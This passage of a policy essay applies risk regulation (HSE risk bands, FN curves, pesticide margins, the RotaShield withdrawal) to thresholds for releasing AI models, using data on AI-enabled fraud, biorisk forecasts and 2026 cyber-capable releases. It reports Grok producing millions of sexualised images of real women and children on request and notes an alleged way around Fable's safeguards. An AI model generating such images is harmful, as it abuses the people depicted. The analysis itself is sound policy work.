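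In 1997 the EPA replaced its one-hour ozone limit with an eight-hour limit of 0.08 parts per million. In *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone*, it gave better protection for children and other at-risk groups as a reason. It lowered the limit to 0.070 in 2015.

The Clean Air Act's protection of sensitive groups works differently from a distributional weight. A pollutant might, for example, harm children with asthma above 60 units and everyone else above 100. If only 2% of a city's people were children with asthma, an analyst who compared total costs and benefits might allow 80 units, even after giving those children extra weight. The law would require a limit below 60, however few of them there were. But the Act protects groups, and Congress did not expect the EPA to guarantee the safety of the single most fragile child. The agency also has to judge how much remaining risk is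 acceptable, because scientists have found no level of ozone that is clearly harmless to everybody.

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children when regulators set pesticide limits. Suppose a pesticide has no visible effect on animals at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators usually divide that dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a safe dose of 0.1 milligrams. The extra margin for children lowers it to 0.01. The EPA can use a smaller margin only if reliable data show that children would still be safe, so a manufacturer gains nothing from a lack of research on children.

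An AI developer could do the same by testing its models against both a small clinic's neglected network and a well-defended one, and basing its capability threshold on the results for the clinic. The drawback is that a much weaker model would reach the threshold, quite possibly one criminals can already use.

### Limits on the risk to each person

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, gives rough boundaries as a person's yearly chance of death:

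- Unacceptable: above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of society. HSE would rule out such an activity whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it.
- Tolerable: below those limits but above 1 in a million, provided the company reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- Broadly acceptable: below 1 in a million.

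In the middle band, a company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefits. HSE combines a limit with cost-benefit analysis because it finds each inadequate alone. A limit can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and cost-benefit analysis doesn't limit the risk one person may have to bear.

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming, forestry and fishing on land and inland waters, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most regulation therefore concerns risks in the middle band, where a company must show that it has taken every reasonable precaution.

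HSE usually calculates the risk to a hypothetical person, such as whoever is most exposed. An employer therefore can't make a dangerous job look safe by replacing the workers every month. For nuclear plants, the assessor imagines neighbours whose habits give them the highest realistic dose of radiation. Using a hypothetical person addresses much of the earlier concern that a developer could average hospital deaths over patients who were never in danger.

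An average can still hide a higher risk to one group. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is within the band that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls broadly acceptable. HSE took firm action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk than everyone else.

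The EPA uses similar numbers, but for a whole lifetime. When it cleans up a hazardous waste site, it generally aims for an added lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for an exposed person. Over 70 years, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year, so the most lenient end of the EPA's range is 70 times as strict as HSE's upper limit for the public. The gap in risk of death is larger still, because not everyone who gets cancer dies of it. The comparison makes HSE look a little too lenient, though, because the EPA's range is a target for a clean-up, while HSE's upper limit is the point above which it would normally rule an activity out.

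### When one accident kills many people

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish a plant that might kill 1,000 neighbours at once from one that kills the same number separately. Safety analysts show the difference with an FN curve, which plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N.

HSE sets a limit at one point on this graph. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a political decision about a group of industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk from the plants, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

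One point doesn't determine how to treat accidents of other sizes, so a regulator has to draw a line through it. Two simple lines pass through HSE's point:

neutral: F = 0.01 ÷ N

averse: F = 0.5 ÷ N²

Two hypothetical plants each kill one person a year on average. At Plant X, a separate accident kills one neighbour every year. Plant Y has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people.

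| Deaths in one accident | Neutral limit, per year | Averse limit, per year | Plant X | Plant Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | Every year | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Never | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | Never | 1 in 1,000 |

Both plants exceed the neutral limit by a factor of 100, so under that limit one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Under the averse limit, Plant X exceeds the limit by a factor of 2 and Plant Y by a factor of 2,000. The Dutch nuclear limits described earlier follow the averse pattern, since an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

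HSE's 2001 document doesn't choose between the lines, but its two limits together lean towards aversion to accidents that kill many people at once. If a plant exposed 1,000 neighbours to the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, one of them would die every ten years on average. If the same number of deaths came in accidents that killed 50 people each, there would be one accident every 500 years, ten times as often as HSE's limit of one every 5,000 years.

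Supporters of aversion point out that a disaster can kill entire families and overwhelm hospitals. Estimates for very rare events are also unreliable, and a stricter limit leaves room for error. HSE adds that society may not tolerate railway disasters even when the risk to each passenger is low.

But a victim loses just as much by dying alone, and giving extra weight to deaths in disasters can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose £10 million would pay for a precaution that prevents ten separate deaths, or for one that prevents five expected deaths in a disaster. A regulator that counted each disaster death three times would choose the second, and on average five more people would die. If disasters do extra damage, an analyst can add that damage to the estimate, where other people can check it. I find this more convincing than a fixed penalty for size, although it doesn't resolve the concern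 about unreliable estimates.

The result also depends on what counts as one activity. HSE assesses all of a company's chemical units on one site together, so the owner can't pass the assessment by dividing the plant on paper. An AI company that assessed each of its models separately could pass even if their combined risk was over the limit.

Misuse A shows the danger of setting only one point. It would kill 20,000 people, yet it would pass because its chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is half of HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more. On the neutral line, the limit for 20,000 deaths is 1 in 2 million a year, and A's chance is 200 times that.

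### RotaShield

All these limits come from one country's view of what its own people should tolerate. The RotaShield vaccine is the best-known case in which such a judgement determined what happened in other countries.

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and nearly every child catches it by age five. Wyeth's RotaShield was the first vaccine against it. The FDA approved it in August 1998, and officials recommended it for American infants at two, four and six months. In trials it had prevented at least half of rotavirus diarrhoea and almost all hospital stays for it.

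In 27 earlier trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The difference was small enough to be chance, but Wyeth listed the condition as a possible side effect.

By July 1999, the US reporting system had received 15 cases of intussusception in infants vaccinated with RotaShield. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause, and Wyeth stopped distribution. Investigators found that the risk in the two weeks after the first dose was 20 to 30 times its normal level. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, this meant one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and almost all patients recover with prompt treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *After Decades,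 Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine* reports that one child died, while *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports no deaths. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, and the CDC's advisers dropped their recommendation to use it the same month.

Rotavirus killed only 20 to 40 American children a year, and the advisers believed that giving fluids by mouth could prevent most of its severe complications. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), a history based on committee transcripts and interviews, finds that officials' concern for public confidence in vaccination also significantly shaped the decision.

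Rotavirus was far more deadly in poor countries. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues, 2003) estimated that it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 children a year, 82% of them in the poorest countries. By the age of five, it killed 1 child in 205 in low-income countries and 1 in 48,680 in high-income ones. The table below applies those rates to 10,000 infants and assumes the vaccine would have prevented half the deaths in both groups of countries.

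| Per 10,000 infants | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths by age five without a vaccine | 49 | 0.2 |
| Deaths the vaccine would prevent | 24 | 0.1 |
| Extra bowel obstructions | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The death rates in the last row, 25% and 1%, come from *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012). The paper uses 25% as a cautious figure for Africa and much of Asia and puts the rate in industrialised countries below 1%. In low-income countries, RotaShield would have prevented roughly 50 to 100 deaths for every death it caused. Even in rich countries it would probably have prevented more deaths than it caused, so the American advisers were not simply counting deaths.

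CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* warned that the decision "may not be applicable to other settings" with a higher burden of disease. But no country with high mortality pursued the vaccine. Health officials in Africa and Asia feared the political consequences of seeming to be a dumping ground for a product that Americans had rejected. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2000, some health ministers were reluctant to use RotaShield, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005). They also had a scientific reason, since Wyeth had run most of its trials in the United States and Finland, and vaccines often work less well in poorer countries.

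*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) describes the withdrawal as prudent for the United States but says the failure to test and use the vaccine elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. That figure is probably too high, because poor countries would have taken time to adopt the vaccine. The World Health Organization recommended two newer vaccines worldwide in 2009, and two years later no low-income country had added either to its national programme. Even slow adoption would still have saved a great many children.

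The newer vaccines also carried a small risk of bowel obstruction, so the organisation at first recommended that infants start them before 15 weeks of age. Many infants in poor countries get their first vaccines later than that. Patel and colleagues calculated that dropping the age limits would prevent 47,200 more rotavirus deaths a year and cause 294 more deaths from bowel obstruction. In 2013 the organisation recommended lifting the limits, according to *Global rotavirus vaccine introductions and coverage*.

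The American decision on RotaShield effectively kept the vaccine out of Ghana and India, although nobody in Washington had the power to ban it there. It ended the supply, damaged the vaccine's reputation and left little reason to pay for trials in poorer countries. A release decision by an American AI company can have the same reach. If the company withholds a model because American hospitals have little to gain from it, clinics abroad may lose a tool they badly need. Releasing the model because American hospitals can withstand the attacks may harm hospitals elsewhere that cannot. A health minister could turn down a vaccine but has no such choice about attacks that arrive over the internet. The CDC's warning about other settings implies that the developer would need to estimate harms and benefits separately for countries with strong and weak defences.

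### Rules for a model release

The per-person limit is the easiest of these rules to write into a release threshold. In misuse C, 20 of 400,000 patients die each year, so each patient's annual risk is 1 in 20,000. Whether that is too high depends on which regulator's limit the developer uses.

| Limit on each person's risk | Deaths allowed per year among 400,000 patients | Result for C |
|---|---|---|
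| HSE's upper limit for the public: 1 in 10,000 a year | 40 | Passes |
| HSE's limit for new housing near a chemical plant: 1 in 100,000 a year | 4 | 5 times too high |
| Top of the EPA's cancer range: about 1 in 700,000 a year | 0.6 | 35 times too high |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level: 1 in a million a year | 0.4 | 50 times too high |

C would pass the first limit but fall in HSE's tolerable band, so the developer couldn't release the model as it is. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards until the next one cost far more than it was worth.

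The housing limit is probably the best fit for model releases. HSE generally advises planners against new homes where a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than its upper limit for the public. The limit is stricter because refusing new homes costs little compared with rebuilding an existing plant. A model is likewise easier to change before release than after, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. HSE also uses somewhat different criteria for hospitals and schools, where people are more vulnerable.

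If half of the deaths occurred among 40,000 patients at the worst-defended hospitals, those patients would face a risk of 1 in 4,000 a year, and C would fail even the most lenient limit in the table.

The developer could also borrow from pesticide law and make the limit ten times stricter for any group on which it has no reliable data. The limit would be 1 in 100,000 for patients at hospitals whose defences it had surveyed and 1 in a million for patients at other hospitals. Surveying those other hospitals might well cost less than the extra safeguards needed to meet the stricter limit.

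A threshold for A would need an FN line as well, because the risk to each person is small enough to meet every limit in the table. The neutral line is easier to defend than the averse one, since it doesn't assume that a death matters more when others die in the same event. QALYs are less suitable for setting a limit, but they could help a developer choose between two safeguards that protect different patients.

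Someone still has to make the estimates. For C, an analyst could start from records of past ransomware attacks on hospitals and what happened to their patients. HSE set its limit for large accidents after studying real plants with known quantities of dangerous chemicals. For A, a developer has no comparable data, so even if it adopted the strictest line on the graph, it might not know which side of the line its model was on.

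## Whether a severity floor leaves out most misuse harm

People report fraud, extortion and sexual abuse every day, but there is no record of engineered pandemics from which to estimate their frequency. The labs' severity floors leave out most of the harm people cause with AI if these everyday crimes account for most of it, but if a pandemic is even slightly likely, the floors may leave out only a small part of the expected harm.

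### Fraud

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began counting complaints that mention AI. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 22,364 of these complaints and reported losing $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Criminals use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly and to fake videos in which celebrities or executives recommend an investment.

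People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, or $352 million. They lost about $112,000 per complaint, four times the average for everyone else. Much of this was presumably retirement savings, which a 75-year-old has little time to earn again. But the tables don't include victims' incomes or how the losses affected them, so an analyst can't apply a distributional weight or work out how many people lost their homes.

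None of these thefts comes near a published floor, and even the whole year's AI-related losses fall short of California's $1 billion.

A dollar total also leaves out some victims of fraud. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment scams and use trafficked people as forced labour.

### Harm that AI caused and harm that only involved it

The $893 million could be too high or too low an estimate of the harm AI caused. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to AI at all, so the total could include someone who invested in a fake company that claimed to trade with AI, even if the criminals wrote every message themselves. But victims who don't notice that criminals used AI won't mention it. The FBI believes this is common in investment fraud, where total losses were $8.6 billion.

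Criminals would also have stolen some of the money without AI. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which criminals claim that a relative is in trouble and may clone the relative's voice. Criminals made such calls to grandparents long before they could clone voices.

Forecasts come closer to measuring what AI adds. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much cybercrime loss people would report to the FBI in 2031. The median answer was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is about 27 times the AI-related losses in the 2025 complaints. It is still a guess, and it reflects progress across the whole industry, so no single release would account for all of it.

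### Sexual images

The cause is clearer for the images that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made in the winter of 2025–26. In late December, users of the social network X began asking it to alter photos of real women and children, for instance to remove their clothes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January and classed 65% as sexualised. Extrapolated to the whole period, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, an average of one every 41 seconds (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. One girl had uploaded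 a selfie taken before school, and Grok edited it to show her in a bikini.

These are counts of images, and nobody has published a count of the people in them. Some users would have found another tool if Grok had refused, but probably not enough to produce 190 images a minute.

Within days, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting and shameful", and Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos.

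A floor that counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage could exclude all three million images. Financial loss is also a very poor measure of this kind of harm. In the FBI's data, 214 AI-related complaints concerned the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, and their reported losses totaled $9,866. The images could count under the EU's broader definition of systemic risk.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a set of reporting rules would detect ten incidents, including this one. On a severity scale that runs up to 5, a single image might score 2 or 3, too low to trigger an international response. The rules detected the episode only because they also group incidents that share a cause. California's law has no such provision. Even for the whole group, the scale had no good way to score distress or loss of dignity.

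### Extortion, spyware and propaganda

The complaint data is least useful for ransomware. Only 16 of the AI-related complaints concerned it, and they reported no losses, but victims can rarely tell whether the criminals used a model. The figure for all ransomware, $32 million from about 3,600 complaints, is also far too low. It normally excludes lost business, wages and equipment, and some organisations report no amount. It also leaves out harm to patients, though healthcare was among the sectors that the most common ransomware groups hit hardest.

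Sextortion, where criminals threaten to publish sexual images of someone, shows that financial loss can be a very poor way to rank harm to victims. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, including cases with and without AI. On average, victims under 20 lost $115 and victims aged 60 or over lost about $2,400. By that measure, the older victims suffered 21 times as much harm, but teenagers may have lost less simply because they have little money.

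AI companies see a different set of crimes, because they can look at what people ask their models to do. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups misusing its models, according to the news outlet WDBO. It also found attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. People watched with spyware may lose their privacy, their sources or their freedom, and a severity floor measured in deaths and dollars leaves out all of these losses.

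The harm from propaganda is even harder to count. A company can count the accounts it bans, but not the people who changed their minds or votes because of what those accounts posted. Gomez and colleagues' rules did flag a campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, partly because it crossed borders and its effects were hard to reverse.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks. That may be reasonable for misleading articles, but investment fraud also works by persuasion, and it accounts for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's data. A model that is better at winning a stranger's trust is presumably more useful to people who run these scams, so persuasion is relevant to a great deal of ordinary harm.

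### How likely a pandemic would have to be

Suppose that misuse of AI adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $14 billion at $14 million per life. This is about 16 times the AI-related losses in the FBI's data, but only a fifth of the cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimated a public release of a model like Mythos Preview would add. They estimated that the release would add $67.9 billion of cybercrime, 73% of it from low-skill criminals.

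The table gives the yearly chance at which the pandemic would do as much expected harm as each kind of crime.

| Yearly losses from crime | Equivalent deaths | Chance of a pandemic that would match them |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related complaints to the FBI: $893 million | 64 | 1 in 157,000 |
| All internet crime reported to the FBI: $20.9 billion | 1,491 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Modelled cybercrime from one public release: $67.9 billion | 4,850 | 1 in 2,060 |

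The pandemic outweighs every row if the added chance is 1 in 1,000, but none of them if it is 1 in a million. Only the first row comes from complaints that mention AI, and the figure in the second row is far more than AI could have caused in 2025.

The table omits sexual images because their harm has no price. If each of the three million images Grok made in eleven days on one social network did as much harm as a theft of about $4,700, their total harm would equal the $14 billion. Many probably did much less harm, and some did far more.

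### What the evidence says about biology

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks related to making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

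So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 times (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

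AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models alone often did better than beginners using them.

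One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that nobody can learn from text. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* when they went through the conversations from Hong's trial. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but rather weak evidence about today's.

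Anthropic has grown less sure of its biology results. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold, with "some uncertainty", but concluded that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold. It criticises Anthropic for relying on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts and for not asking anyone outside the company to check the result.

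None of these tests gives the chance of a pandemic. For that, analysts have to ask people to guess:

- *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. Models already had one of those abilities, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.
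- Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. If AI crossed two thresholds and nobody took further precautions, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000.
- Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

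If the median experts are right, a severity floor still covers most of the expected harm. A rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, valued at about $17 billion, and Righetti's estimate implies ten times as many. Both values are far above the losses from AI-related fraud in the FBI's data, and Righetti's also exceeds the modelled losses from cybercrime.

The guesses vary widely, though. Someone who gave 0.005% would expect about 5 deaths a year from outbreaks that kill 100,000 people, with or without AI. Valued at $14 million each, those deaths come to $70 million, less than a tenth of the AI-related losses. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had also expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks in Hong's trial, but only 5% did. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 9 raised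 it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Safeguards also change the comparison. In the survey of 46 experts, the median risk estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% when respondents assumed that developers protect their models and the law requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. AI would then add only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, or at least 100 expected deaths a year. Those deaths are valued at $1.4 billion, which is not much more than the losses Americans reported from AI-related fraud in 2025 and much less than the cost of cybercrime in Anterola's model.

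So a floor can direct attention to most of the harm that exists before safeguards, yet leave out most of the harm that remains when the company decides on a release. As a company's protections against pandemics improve, people like the pensioners and the schoolgirl make up a larger share of the remaining victims.

### Whether other policies protect these victims

Developers reply that they deal with smaller harms through usage policies and monitoring. This reply has some merit. Anthropic found the spyware vendors and propagandists by monitoring how people use its models, and X could restrict Grok within a couple of weeks because it ran the service itself.

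But X acted after users had made about three million sexualised images. Monitoring also works only where a company applies it. Gaps can last for months even for the gravest threats, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web.

A stronger reply would be that smaller harms also affect releases, as they sometimes have. In 2019 OpenAI released its text model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, partly because it worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. In 2024 it gave only a small group of partners access to Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool, because of misuse risk. Although GPT-2 came out four years before the first frontier safety framework and Voice Engine is a specialised tool, both decisions show that a developer can hold something back without expecting thousands of deaths.

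The limits that companies announce before releasing today's most capable models mostly concern the threats in their frameworks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Some of those safeguards probably also protect small businesses from hackers. They do much less for someone who loses a pension to a con artist, since that kind of fraud takes no hacking or biology.

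The frameworks don't require a company to report whether concerns about fraud or sexual images delayed or changed a release. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often this happens, and a company that takes such harms seriously gets little credit.

### Data that would settle the question

Better crime reports would make one side of the comparison less uncertain. The FBI could separate complaints in which criminals probably used AI from those that only mention it. It could also ask victims how much of their savings they lost and whether they suffered lasting harm. Developers could help by matching banned accounts to police reports, since they often don't know whom a criminal hurt and the police don't know which model was used. To estimate what AI added, analysts would need to compare these crimes with similar ones committed without it.

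Reports also need to add up related incidents. Gomez and colleagues point out that European financial firms already have to combine computer failures that share a cause. Banks also track fraud against its normal level and respond when losses rise too far above it. A developer could do the same with reports of sexual images if companies first agreed on what to count.

Few countries could collect such data today. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) ranks crime and other misuse among the most pressing harms from AI, but finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. New laws may not provide this data either. The duties in one legislative proposal by Anthropic prioritize biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make these worse.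 Those priorities leave out most fraud and sexual images.

Near misses matter most for the other side of the comparison, because they are the closest thing to a record of attacks that have never succeeded. But they are easily left out, as when Gomez and colleagues applied their rules and excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

Repeating Hong's trial with current models would also help. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without it. The median forecast of the chance of a major outbreak rose to 0.7%. The forecasters' answers moved much closer together after they had seen one real result and each other's reasoning, though no trial can measure the true chance of a pandemic.

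## Who was protected first when models with strong hacking abilities were released in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI developers decided who should be protected from hacking first. A model that can break into computers can also find the flaws attackers would use, so whoever gets it first can fix their systems before criminals have a similar model. Nobody has yet had to make this kind of decision about an engineered pandemic.

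### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy had contained no cyber category since February. This is hard to reconcile with Wondrasek's (2026) claim, in *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, that the policy mandated the restriction. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more for potential victims than its policy required, but the policy gave it no guidance on whom to protect first.

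Project Glasswing's founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

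This threshold works much like a severity floor, except that it determines who gets help. Most countries have fewer than 100 million people, so an attack that shut down every hospital in one of them would usually fall below the threshold unless it spread abroad. A rural clinic could never qualify, but the company that writes its software might.

Anthropic had a good reason to keep the group small. It said in June that it didn't have safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Partners also had to meet security requirements, because criminals could steal access from a careless partner. Unfortunately, this means the organisations with the weakest defences are the least suitable partners.

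The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the founding partners, although Britain's AI Security Institute had access. According to Wondrasek, ENISA got access on 1 June after weeks of negotiation. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of an alleged way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and ENISA lost its access after 11 days. Wondrasek's account comes from a software company's blog, so its details may be unreliable. Anthropic released new versions of both models in November.

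Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached 1 in 1,000 of them by June. Its partners are in "more than 15" countries, so most of the world probably has no partner. Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the countries, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them are poor. The company says it intends to reach much further.

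In *The Rich Have Cyber Bodyguards*, Blakeley (2026) argues that the poor are most at risk because large companies can pay for security and absorb their losses. She is writing about cybersecurity in general, but her argument counts against this order of protection. It applies fairly well to Glasswing's founding partners, several of which already had some of the best security teams in the world.

### Whether repairs reach people without access

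Anthropic's best reply is that a clinic doesn't need the model if the companies that write its software have it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic argues that by fixing them, the partners reduce the risk for billions of people who use the software.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox normally updates itself, so a pensioner in Bangladesh gets the same repairs as a bank in London without doing anything. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used in billions of devices, that would have let criminals set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Repairing that flaw protects people who might otherwise type their passwords into the copy. A clinic with its own access to the model would probably have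 achieved less, since it doesn't write software and may employ nobody who could act on a list of flaws.

Some benefits stay with the partners. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after criminals took over a customer's email account, but customers of other banks did not have this help.

The larger problem is that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the figures for 22 May. By then, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. To Anthropic's knowledge, the projects had fixed 97 of the flaws (6%), including 75 of the 530 most serious.

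Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Meanwhile, companies that used one of Anthropic's public models to scan their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually go through volunteers. The comparison is rough, because the open-source projects were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and Anthropic may have missed some repairs they made quietly. But organisations with paid staff had an advantage.

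Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. That average probably includes only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, in which case it will rise as they get to the harder ones.

Users then have to install the repair. Anthropic acknowledges that this often takes a long time and asks developers to be more persistent with people who run old versions. The argument that repairs protect everyone is therefore much weaker for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer stopped supporting it years ago than for a browser that updates itself.

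### What OpenAI did before releasing Astra

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a rule for this situation. Its Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development of a model at the Critical cyber level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal uses of Astra that fell short of its new security controls and monitored the model's other work as an agent, but it did not stop all work on the model. eWeek reported on 19 August that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of one type. That run resumed on 28 August.

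OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It didn't say when it had specified those safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the work that continued in August complied with the rule. The public release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations that day and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, so defenders had very little time with it before the public did. It reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI did not say how it chose the testers. Unlike Glasswing, this release relied on safeguards to keep the most dangerous abilities from everyone else.

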